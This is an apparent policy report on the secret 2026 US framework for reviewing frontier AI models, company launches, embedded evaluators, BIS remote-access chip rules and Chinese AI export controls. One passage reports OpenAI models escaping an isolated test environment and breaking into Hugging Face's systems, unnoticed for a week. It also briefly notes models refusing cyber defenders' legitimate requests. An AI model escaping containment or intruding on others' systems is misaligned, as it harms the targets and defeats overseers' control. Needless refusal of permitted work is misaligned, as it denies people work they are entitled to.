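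Axios reported in September that even the companies that saw the document could not scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory. Officials told companies that they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News checked, and on 13 October, the date of Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think-tank, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a company that takes part can still share models with foreign governments.

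The June order classifies the test of cyber capabilities but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that others defended the secrecy on grounds of national security, or because the document would change with the technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that officials might have to classify the test, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

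Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings and spoke to Axios:

- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework defines neither of those terms clearly.
- While the government has a model, for up to 30 days, it must stay in a high-security environment with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
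- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the definition. The preference for nearly finished models makes sense if testers want to examine the safeguards that customers will face, but it also means a company will usually have set a launch date by the time testers find a problem.

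The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to explain on security grounds, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. Publishing a model already takes it outside most export rules and now keeps it out of this review too. According to the leaked text, nothing in the framework restricts open models once a company has released them. A day after the leak, the Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

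The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. This mattered because that July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't find out for a week. One of the models was unreleased, so a review shortly before launch might have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### What critics asked for

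In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. Secrecy may also defeat the government's purpose, because the review is voluntary and people in the industry told Semafor that companies might stay out if they knew too little about it. Senators had already asked in August for the standards behind any restriction on a model's release.

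Other critics proposed ways to open up the process without revealing the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which already work with the security agencies and take no money from AI developers, assess the standards independently. It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

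In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review frontier models and compares the process with older export controls. Those controls used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. An exporter could tell whether a rule applied without knowing how the NSA would attack the product. De Mooy would give AI developers similar public thresholds, along with published criteria for early access, written reasons and a right of appeal.

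De Mooy also wants silence to count as consent when the time for a review runs out, as it does for departments reviewing an export licence. Under her proposal, a company could release its model on the thirty-first day unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. The June order does not specify what follows the 30 days, and the GPT-5.6 talks had no published end date.

De Mooy adds that, within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If so, the public now learns less about government testing than it did in 2024, when CAISI's predecessor published its findings on an Anthropic model.

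### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed work on its next major model before any known request from officials. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model, called Astra, and that it would delay development and release until it had stronger safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework requires such safeguards at that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may be the first time a leading laboratory has committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

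Three days later OpenAI offered vetted security specialists GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refuses fewer of their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that several companies' models had often refused defenders' requests. After the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model because Anthropic's models had refused its requests.

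By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built a complete attack on a well-protected browser, which GPT-5.6 had not managed, and could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the company's reported tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considered the remaining risk low enough for release but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

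Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, that this group included the US government. OpenAI would not name the other organisations. The government was therefore both a reviewer of the model and one of the first users of its strongest abilities.

Altman confirmed the review in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said it was voluntary but "we of course did it", and called it a "productive process". On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

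Astra was far more capable of hacking than GPT-5.6, yet OpenAI planned a shorter wait between releasing it to the first customers and to the general public. The shorter wait may reflect work done before the launch rather than less concern among officials. OpenAI had spent weeks on safeguards and had separated the most dangerous functions from the product it sold to everyone. The government also reviewed Astra before its launch, whereas much of the negotiation over GPT-5.6 took place in public after that model had launched. OpenAI has not said when the Astra review began or ended, so outsiders cannot tell whether it affected the release date.

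### Gemini 4 Carbon and the new Claude models

Google launched its own channel for early access, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describes it as a way for governments and trusted partners to use Google's most advanced cyber defence tools. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, it offered the model first to a group of cyber defenders and planned to add partners through Fairwind. It also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing before release, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a listing in a software directory.

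Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription, which started at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). The limited stage lasted thirteen days, as it had for GPT-5.6. Officials had asked OpenAI for that stage, but there is no evidence that they asked Google for one. Google may simply have wanted to give defenders a head start.

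The day before Carbon's general release, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It made Fable generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to its September model. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Astra second among all models in its November note *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

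It is not clear whether officials reviewed these models before their release, although Anthropic had promised five months earlier, in June, to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and to work with officials on future releases.

| Model | Limited access | General release | Known government role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, about 20 partners | 9 July | Asked for the limits and tested the model |
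| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, selected organisations | Planned for the following days | Reviewed the model before launch |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | From the week of 28 October, cyber defenders | 10 November | Google reported taking part in voluntary testing |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No separate stage announced | 9 November | Not established |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | From 9 November, by application | None | Not established |

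### Assessors inside the companies

The government's review stayed secret, but Anthropic and OpenAI published the terms on which they let private assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

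OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and its main power is to publish what it finds. Government testers reportedly no longer publish their assessments of models, but they work for a government that can restrict a company's exports. The two kinds of review also cover partly different subjects. The June order concerns cyber capabilities, while an assessor inside a company can examine how it trains and supervises its models,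 which is closer to what went wrong in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) explains that they told the US government first, and that they are not naming the algorithms or revealing their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

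On 2 December, before the public knew why, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

This differs from a pre-release model review because the companies were withholding knowledge that their models had produced. In the 1990s officials demanded licences from people who wanted to publish encryption code, whereas in December 2026 the companies went to the government themselves. It is not known whether officials asked them to keep the methods secret. The episode shows that the companies and the security agencies now share sensitive information quickly, but not that the companies needed permission to disclose the methods.

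### Is it a licensing system?

Conner makes the fullest case that this is licensing in practice, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. Officials set the standards, influence who gets a model early and, in his view, decide when a company may release it. The export order against Anthropic then works as an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Thierer, whose free-market politics are far from Conner's, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Before the GPT-5.6 launch, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" made up of individual interventions without clear rules.

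A licensing system normally has four elements: a duty to apply, a standard for judging applications, a decision, and a penalty for going ahead without a licence.

| Element | Ordinary export licence | Review of new AI models since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Regulations set out when a company needs a licence | None in law |
| Standard | Mostly public, with room for judgement | A classified cyber threshold and an unpublished framework with vague terms |
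| Decision | A formal approval or refusal | A reported "green light" for GPT-5.6, which the White House denies |
| Penalty | Fines and prison | None for declining a review, but officials can turn to export law |

The most obvious weakness in Conner's case is that companies have no duty to apply. In practice, this matters less for the leading companies. In June an official told Axios that any model reaching the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first, and the source on GPT-5.6 described the request as "what's happening with models of that caliber". These remarks suggest that the administration expected this of any sufficiently capable model. There is little sign that it expected the same of smaller companies, many of which have not seen the framework.

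The evidence that officials decide whether models are released is weaker than Conner suggests. He wrote in August that the administration had gone from promising never to license models to "individually approving" the latest ones, but he could then point to only one approval, for GPT-5.6. OpenAI has since confirmed that officials reviewed Astra, but not that it waited for their answer before releasing it. Google reportedly took part in testing, but that shows even less about who chose the release date.

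Officials are not known to have penalized anyone for declining the voluntary review. But the June order against Anthropic, and Kessler's reminder to Congress in July that BIS still had such tools, make the threat of a penalty credible. The legal force of such a penalty would depend on the untested theory that using a model remotely is an export, which would not clearly cover a release confined to Americans.

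Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes technology companies pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". De Mooy points out that a company can advertise that its model has completed a government review. The companies may also share the government's fears, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI delayed Astra under its own rules, and Altman said working closely with official safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

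Some of the reasons for cooperating still involve government pressure. A company that cooperates to protect its contracts does so because officials can take them away, as Anthropic learned from the Pentagon. Judge Lin's August ruling makes that kind of retaliation riskier for the government, though it did not concern the review of new models.

Pressure best explains how GPT-5.6 was released, because OpenAI had planned an open launch but accepted an alternative it disliked. The main delay to Astra looks voluntary. Too little is public to tell which explanation fits Carbon and the November Claude models. De facto licensing therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, and is a plausible but unproven description of the system since August.

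Conner's warning about abuse holds however that question is answered. He imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He has no evidence that this happened, but under unpublished rules the public might never find out if it did. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and court review. Several bills before Congress would replace the framework with a statute.

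Until then, the clearest test of the White House's claim that the release decision belongs to the companies would be for one to release a covered model over officials' objections. If officials did nothing, the claim would be much easier to believe.

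## November 2026: export licences reach cloud customers

In November 2026, while the review of new AI models was still voluntary and its rules unpublished, the Commerce Department issued a public, binding rule on the chips that run the models. Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The company needs the licence even if the buyer is a reputable firm in a friendly country.

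The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips anywhere in the world, and BIS has now limited renting them too. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS relied on ECRA to skip the usual notice and comment. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Coverage depends on a data centre's customers rather than its location, so even one in Norway can be covered, although Johnson describes the restrictions as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

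### How much is significant

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS used for the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule. One Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre passes the threshold when it supplies such customers with about 760 H100s, or about 380 chips twice as powerful.

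This limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. That rule restricted renting only for training runs of at least 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 760 H100s would take about ten years to complete a run of that size. BIS now says it wants to keep these customers from "training or running" advanced models. The low limit suits that wider aim because a company can run a large model for its own users on a few hundred chips.

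Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. But a customer who rents 500 chips from each of three unconnected operators appears to stay below the limit. It is also unclear whether two Chinese tenants with 500 chips each at one site would together exceed the limit, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to send BIS comments on how to calculate the totals.

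### Checking the customers

BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in the embargoed places owns or controls them, even through other companies. The licence requirement depends on what a company knows, but under the EAR "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier takes a risk if it avoids asking.

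A chip distributor has to ask the data centre about its tenants, and the data centre has to ask those tenants who owns them. Because the rule also covers indirect access, the data centre needs to know whether a tenant is renting for somebody else. If a reseller in Singapore rents 1,000 chips and sublets them to a company in Beijing, the Beijing company counts as the customer.

The unfinished 2024 cloud proposal would have required identity checks under emergency powers. Operators must now make similar checks under export law to keep their supply of chips. The requirement also applies directly to foreign operators, whom the 2024 proposal would have covered only as resellers of American services.

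BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next. It reasoned that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption spares some of China's largest internet businesses, but it is harder to enforce than the rest of the rule. A cloud provider can look up where a customer has its headquarters, but to apply the exemption it also has to know what the customer is doing. The same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. In 2009 BIS had assumed that a cloud provider could not see which application its customer was running.

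### One building in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 4,000 Nvidia H200 chips from an American supplier for a data centre in Johor. It plans to rent 3,000 of them to an American software company and 1,000 to an AI laboratory based in Shanghai. Each H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so the laboratory's share comes to about 15.8 million TPP.

In October 2026 the supplier could in practice have shipped the whole order without a licence, because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. The laboratory would have needed a licence to buy its 1,000 chips and install them in the same building. Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz that BIS guidance issued on 31 May confirmed that such purchases had required one since November 2023. But the laboratory could rent the chips from the Malaysian company.

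The same order now needs a licence for two reasons. The laboratory's share is above the threshold, and BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips exported to Malaysia and four other countries (Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the customers are. BIS says it will consider applications involving customers like the laboratory case by case, so it may approve the order, refuse it or attach conditions.

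As BIS describes the control, it covers chips going to a data centre that serves such customers, and does not distinguish between tenants' chips. Officials could therefore also delay the American tenant's 3,000 chips because of who is renting the other 1,000. The operator could cut the laboratory's share to 750 chips, just under the threshold, or move the laboratory's chips to a separate site. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating customers in this way.

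| Who buys chips for a site in Malaysia | Who rents them | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator | Malaysian companies | No licence in practice | Licence, because of the country |
| Malaysian operator | Shanghai laboratory, 1,000 chips | No licence in practice | Licence, because of the country and the customer |
| American cloud company | Malaysian companies | No licence in practice | No licence, but regular reports |
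| American cloud company | Shanghai laboratory, 1,000 chips | No licence in practice | Licence, because of the customer |
| Shanghai laboratory | Nobody | Licence | Licence |

BIS chose the five countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning buyers may pass chips on to somebody who could not lawfully get them. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The country requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as somebody reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Johor without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has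 to wait for one. Washington may find American firms easier to supervise, but the exclusion also gives them a commercial advantage.

BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export system. In 2025 BIS had offered to double a country's cap in return for official assurances, so the new rule relies more on threats. Elsewhere it is looser on paper than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS formally removed that rule, which ended the licence requirement for most of the world, and returned to its earlier list of countries, plus the five.

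A separate part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip.

### Licensing the chip instead of the service

BIS told cloud companies in 2009 that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR, and it has not withdrawn that view. But the chips themselves are subject to the EAR, even if they were made in Taiwan, because BIS claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS can therefore require a licence for a chip based on how the buyer will use it. It has long done this with goods bound for missile or chemical weapons programmes, and it once put conditions on the remote use of some exported computers. The new rule uses this power to forbid buyers from renting out the chips' computing power to certain customers without permission.

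The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position but not entirely overturned it. In practice, one licensing decision now settles both whether the chips may go to the data centre and whether the Chinese customer may rent them there, which used to be separate questions. To that extent, export control and cloud access rules have merged in law for data centres abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have merged them, but nobody ever had to comply with it.

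BIS's method is weaker once the chips have arrived. An operator that later begins renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company needs a licence, because the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer includes a new use or user for an item within the same foreign country. But an operator that keeps an existing tenant on existing chips exports nothing and changes neither the use nor the user. BIS has given such operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat suggests BIS's main leverage over them is their need for more chips.

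Lawyers also disagree with BIS about what the law allowed before the rule. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Wiley writes that export controls did not previously stop data centres from providing this access. The disagreement matters to operators who relied on BIS's published opinions when they signed long leases with Chinese tenants.

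BIS's method also depends on a chip leaving the United States. If a company in Shanghai rents machines in Virginia, nobody has exported them, and BIS presents the rule as one about overseas data centres. Congress could fill this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under the EAR through the internet or the cloud. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, whether the machines are in Virginia or Johor.

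The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. Two Republican senators, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, back the Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill still needs Senate approval and the president's signature, and there is no public sign of a Senate vote. Crowell & Moring expected cloud companies to face closer scrutiny of their foreign customers and to need records of individual transactions. BIS has already placed part of that burden on operators abroad, but a statute would last longer than the BIS rule, which a later administration could remove as this one removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

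### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, directed the work and wrote the rule themselves. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". In *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published days earlier, The Information cited two people familiar with the process who said that Commerce was finalising the rule.

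These accounts are compatible, since BIS would have had to prepare and publish the regulation no matter who chose its contents. But they don't explain why BIS wanted the public to know that others had written it. BIS may have been distancing itself from a rule that chip companies would dislike, or the White House may have taken over because it thought Commerce was moving too slowly. The Information wrote that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. A letter to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites a Politico report from June that Commerce had dropped tighter guidance on China for chipmakers. These sources make the second explanation plausible, but neither shows who made the decision or when.

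A scandal at Nvidia probably affected the rule's timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. (Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. But the rule runs to 132 pages and companies had long expected something like it, so the scandal probably had less effect on its contents.

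The Treasury helped write the rule on rented computing power, after being involved in other AI controls earlier in the year. Trump's June order made it one of the leaders of the review of new models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the calls that preceded the export order against Anthropic. The same senior officials are therefore involved in several of the four controls, whichever agency has the legal power. Companies still apply to BIS for licences under ECRA, and Defense, Energy and State usually review the applications. The Treasury has no regular vote on who gets a licence, although it helped decide which customers need one.

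### The chips sold to China

While officials were preparing to restrict rented chips, they made it easier to sell some of the same chips to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to approved customers there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such applications, and they now consider them case by case if each chip has a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The exporter must meet several conditions:

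- Sales of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.
- The exports may not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory has to check each shipment, usually by testing a sample.
- The Chinese buyer has to screen its own remote users, and the application has to list those in China, Russia and six other countries.

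Chips made abroad have to enter the United States for testing, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), in The Computer & Internet Lawyer, explains that they would then presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff, so the testing requirement would also bring in revenue. The list of remote users matters more for cloud access. It shows that, ten months before the November rule, BIS had already made a chip licence depend partly on who would use the chips over a network.

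The January rule changed how officials judge applications but did not approve any sales. BIS expected to receive about 100 more applications a year as a result. The rule kept the presumption that applications to supply Chinese companies' data centres outside China would be refused. This leads to an odd result for the Shanghai laboratory if it wants 1,000 H200s.

| How the laboratory gets 1,000 H200s | Licence needed? | How officials approach it |
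|---|---|---|
| Buys them from the United States for a site in Shanghai | Yes | Case by case, if the January conditions are met |
| Buys them for its own site in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of refusal |
| Rents them from a new data centre in Malaysia | Yes, for the chips' supplier | Case by case |
| Rents them in the United States | Not under either rule | Outside both rules |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the H200 policy as ambiguous and hard to enforce, and argues that the extra chips will help China develop better frontier models. Sold chips are also harder to control than rented ones, because a cloud operator can cut off a customer but no one can recall a chip from China. If officials mainly feared what Chinese laboratories might train, they would have reason to regulate rented chips less strictly than sold ones.

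BIS responds that the January conditions preserve the American lead because they cap the number of chips, exclude the most powerful ones and put American customers first. Renting chips had no such cap. Together, the two rules seem intended more to let officials decide how much American computing power Chinese companies get than to deny it to them. This gives officials more discretion than the old presumption of refusal did and makes their decisions harder for companies to predict.

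### American models remain outside

The November rule controls rented computing power, not the use of American AI models. A company in Shanghai that sends questions to a closed model isn't renting the machines in the sense BIS describes. There may be disputes over heavy use, because it can keep hundreds of chips busy and the rule mentions "indirect" access to computing power. But BIS says its target is companies that want the chips to train or run their own models.

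The rule moved models further from export control in one respect, by removing category 4E091. Morrison Foerster notes that this was the only entry on the Commerce Control List written for the weights of advanced AI models. BIS had not enforced the entry, but could have revived or rewritten it. A company sending the weights of a closed model to a buyer in Germany is now subject to the general rules on destinations, military uses and listed parties, as it was in 2024. To stop a particular model, officials can still send an is-informed letter, as they did in June.

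The chip licence does not depend on the security review of new models either. BIS looks at where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents, not at what the NSA or CAISI finds when it tests a model. An American laboratory could be waiting for the government to finish testing its new model while its cloud provider waits for a licence for the chips in Johor that will run the model. Different officials would handle the two cases, and a decision in one would not settle the other.

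The Remote Access Security Act could bring models back under export licensing. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill covers remote access to items under the EAR, which include chips and most unpublished American software. Depending on how Congress defines remote access, BIS might then be able to require a licence for using a model on its provider's servers. Lutnick claimed that power in June without clear statutory authority.

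## China, the European Union and US allies, 2023 to 2026

In June 2026 the United States used an export order to halt a public release, and by November it had combined export control with cloud access rules for data centres abroad. Other governments hold some of the same powers. Since 2023 China has required a security assessment before many public launches, and in 2026 it began developing an export control for AI models. The European Union can examine models under one law, and its member states license exports under another. Most other countries have no frontier developer to control, so their problem is keeping access to foreign models.

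### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, but not to research or internal company tools. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that could influence what people think or help them organise. Hogue-Spears writes in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the provider of such a service must complete a government security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. Inspectors also collect information about the training data, how the algorithm works and the safety controls.

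Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the measures took effect. By April 2025, companies had filed 346 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

China had thus tied public release to security review by law almost three years before the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But the Chinese assessment includes political content rules that Hogue-Spears notes American companies would refuse, while the American review tests a model's ability to hack. The Chinese measures also apply only within China, so a company in Hangzhou can serve customers in Frankfurt without a filing. Because the measures regulate services rather than models, they may not cover a laboratory that only posts weights for others to run.

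Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to extend this system when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos. Regulators could add tests of hacking and autonomous behaviour, require a new review after retraining, and attach access conditions to the registration. The closest official step so far is non-binding guidance from September 2025, which lists loss of control among the risks and recommends "circuit breakers" that people can operate. Hogue-Spears also argues that companies can plan around China's published requirements but not around the unpublished American framework. This is probably true of the paperwork, but a count of 346 filings doesn't show how many companies regulators turned away or how long the others waited.

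### Manus and the July talks

In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planner, ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Meta had already completed the deal, for roughly $2 billion. The commission acted under China's national security review of foreign investment, which resembles the American review of foreign takeovers. The order concerned ownership of Manus and did not restrict who could use its products.

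The Commerce Ministry was meanwhile considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. It spent about a month discussing such access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report based on three unnamed people. The talks included unreleased models. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that officials discussed both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future models or never take effect. Officials also considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

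Reuters published its report a week after Fable 5 came back online, so the talks overlapped with the American order against Anthropic, but there is no evidence that one caused the other. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and a company cannot publish a file for Chinese users alone. To keep an open model from foreigners, the ministry would have had to stop the model's open release for everyone, much as Anthropic had to switch off Fable for Americans too.

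### The October draft

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a milder proposal, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Exporters can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies but not prohibited ones. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

The prohibited group includes AI that writes and alters malicious code, and the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The restricted group includes AI that helps find software flaws. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that this group could also include any model with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Like the former American threshold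 of 10^26 training operations, the parameter count measures size rather than danger, but anyone who has the weights can check it. The capability test may catch smaller models that perform as well as larger ones.

In answers to reporters, which the Chinese financial site JRJ reprinted in *Commerce Ministry responds on adding AI to the export catalogue* (2026), the ministry also said that foreign use counts as an export only if restricted technology moves out of China. By this test, a foreign customer who uses a model through an API, a website or an app receives no technology, even if the model itself is restricted. BIS reasoned in much the same way in its cloud opinions of 2009 to 2014, but Lutnick departed from that reasoning in June.

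Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou has a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, and a bank in Frankfurt wants to use it.

| How the bank gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, on servers in China | Not an export |
| On the laboratory's own cloud in Europe | An export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| By downloading weights the laboratory has published | Publication gets an automatic licence; published technology is then outside the rules |
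| As a private copy on the bank's own servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence |

The ministry says a company with an automatic licence can export more or less as soon as it reports. In the last two rows, as under American law, the laboratory would oddly face closer scrutiny for giving the model to one bank than for giving it to everyone. But a Chinese company would have to notify the ministry before publishing its weights, whereas an American company can publish without telling BIS. Americans who posted free encryption code after 2000 had to notify officials in a similar way.

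Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register with the ministry, stating the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week. The ministry therefore now learns about some important open releases beforehand, and it could use the same procedure to block them if it stopped granting licences automatically.

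Officials said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The controls may also have a commercial motive. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said the catalogue could keep advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked". Public comment closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

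### Three authorities in Beijing

| Authority | What starts a review | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | A public AI service in China that could influence opinion | The launch in China |
| National Development and Reform Commission | A foreign investment that raises security concerns | The investment, even after completion |
| Commerce Ministry, with the science ministry | A listed technology leaving China | The transfer |

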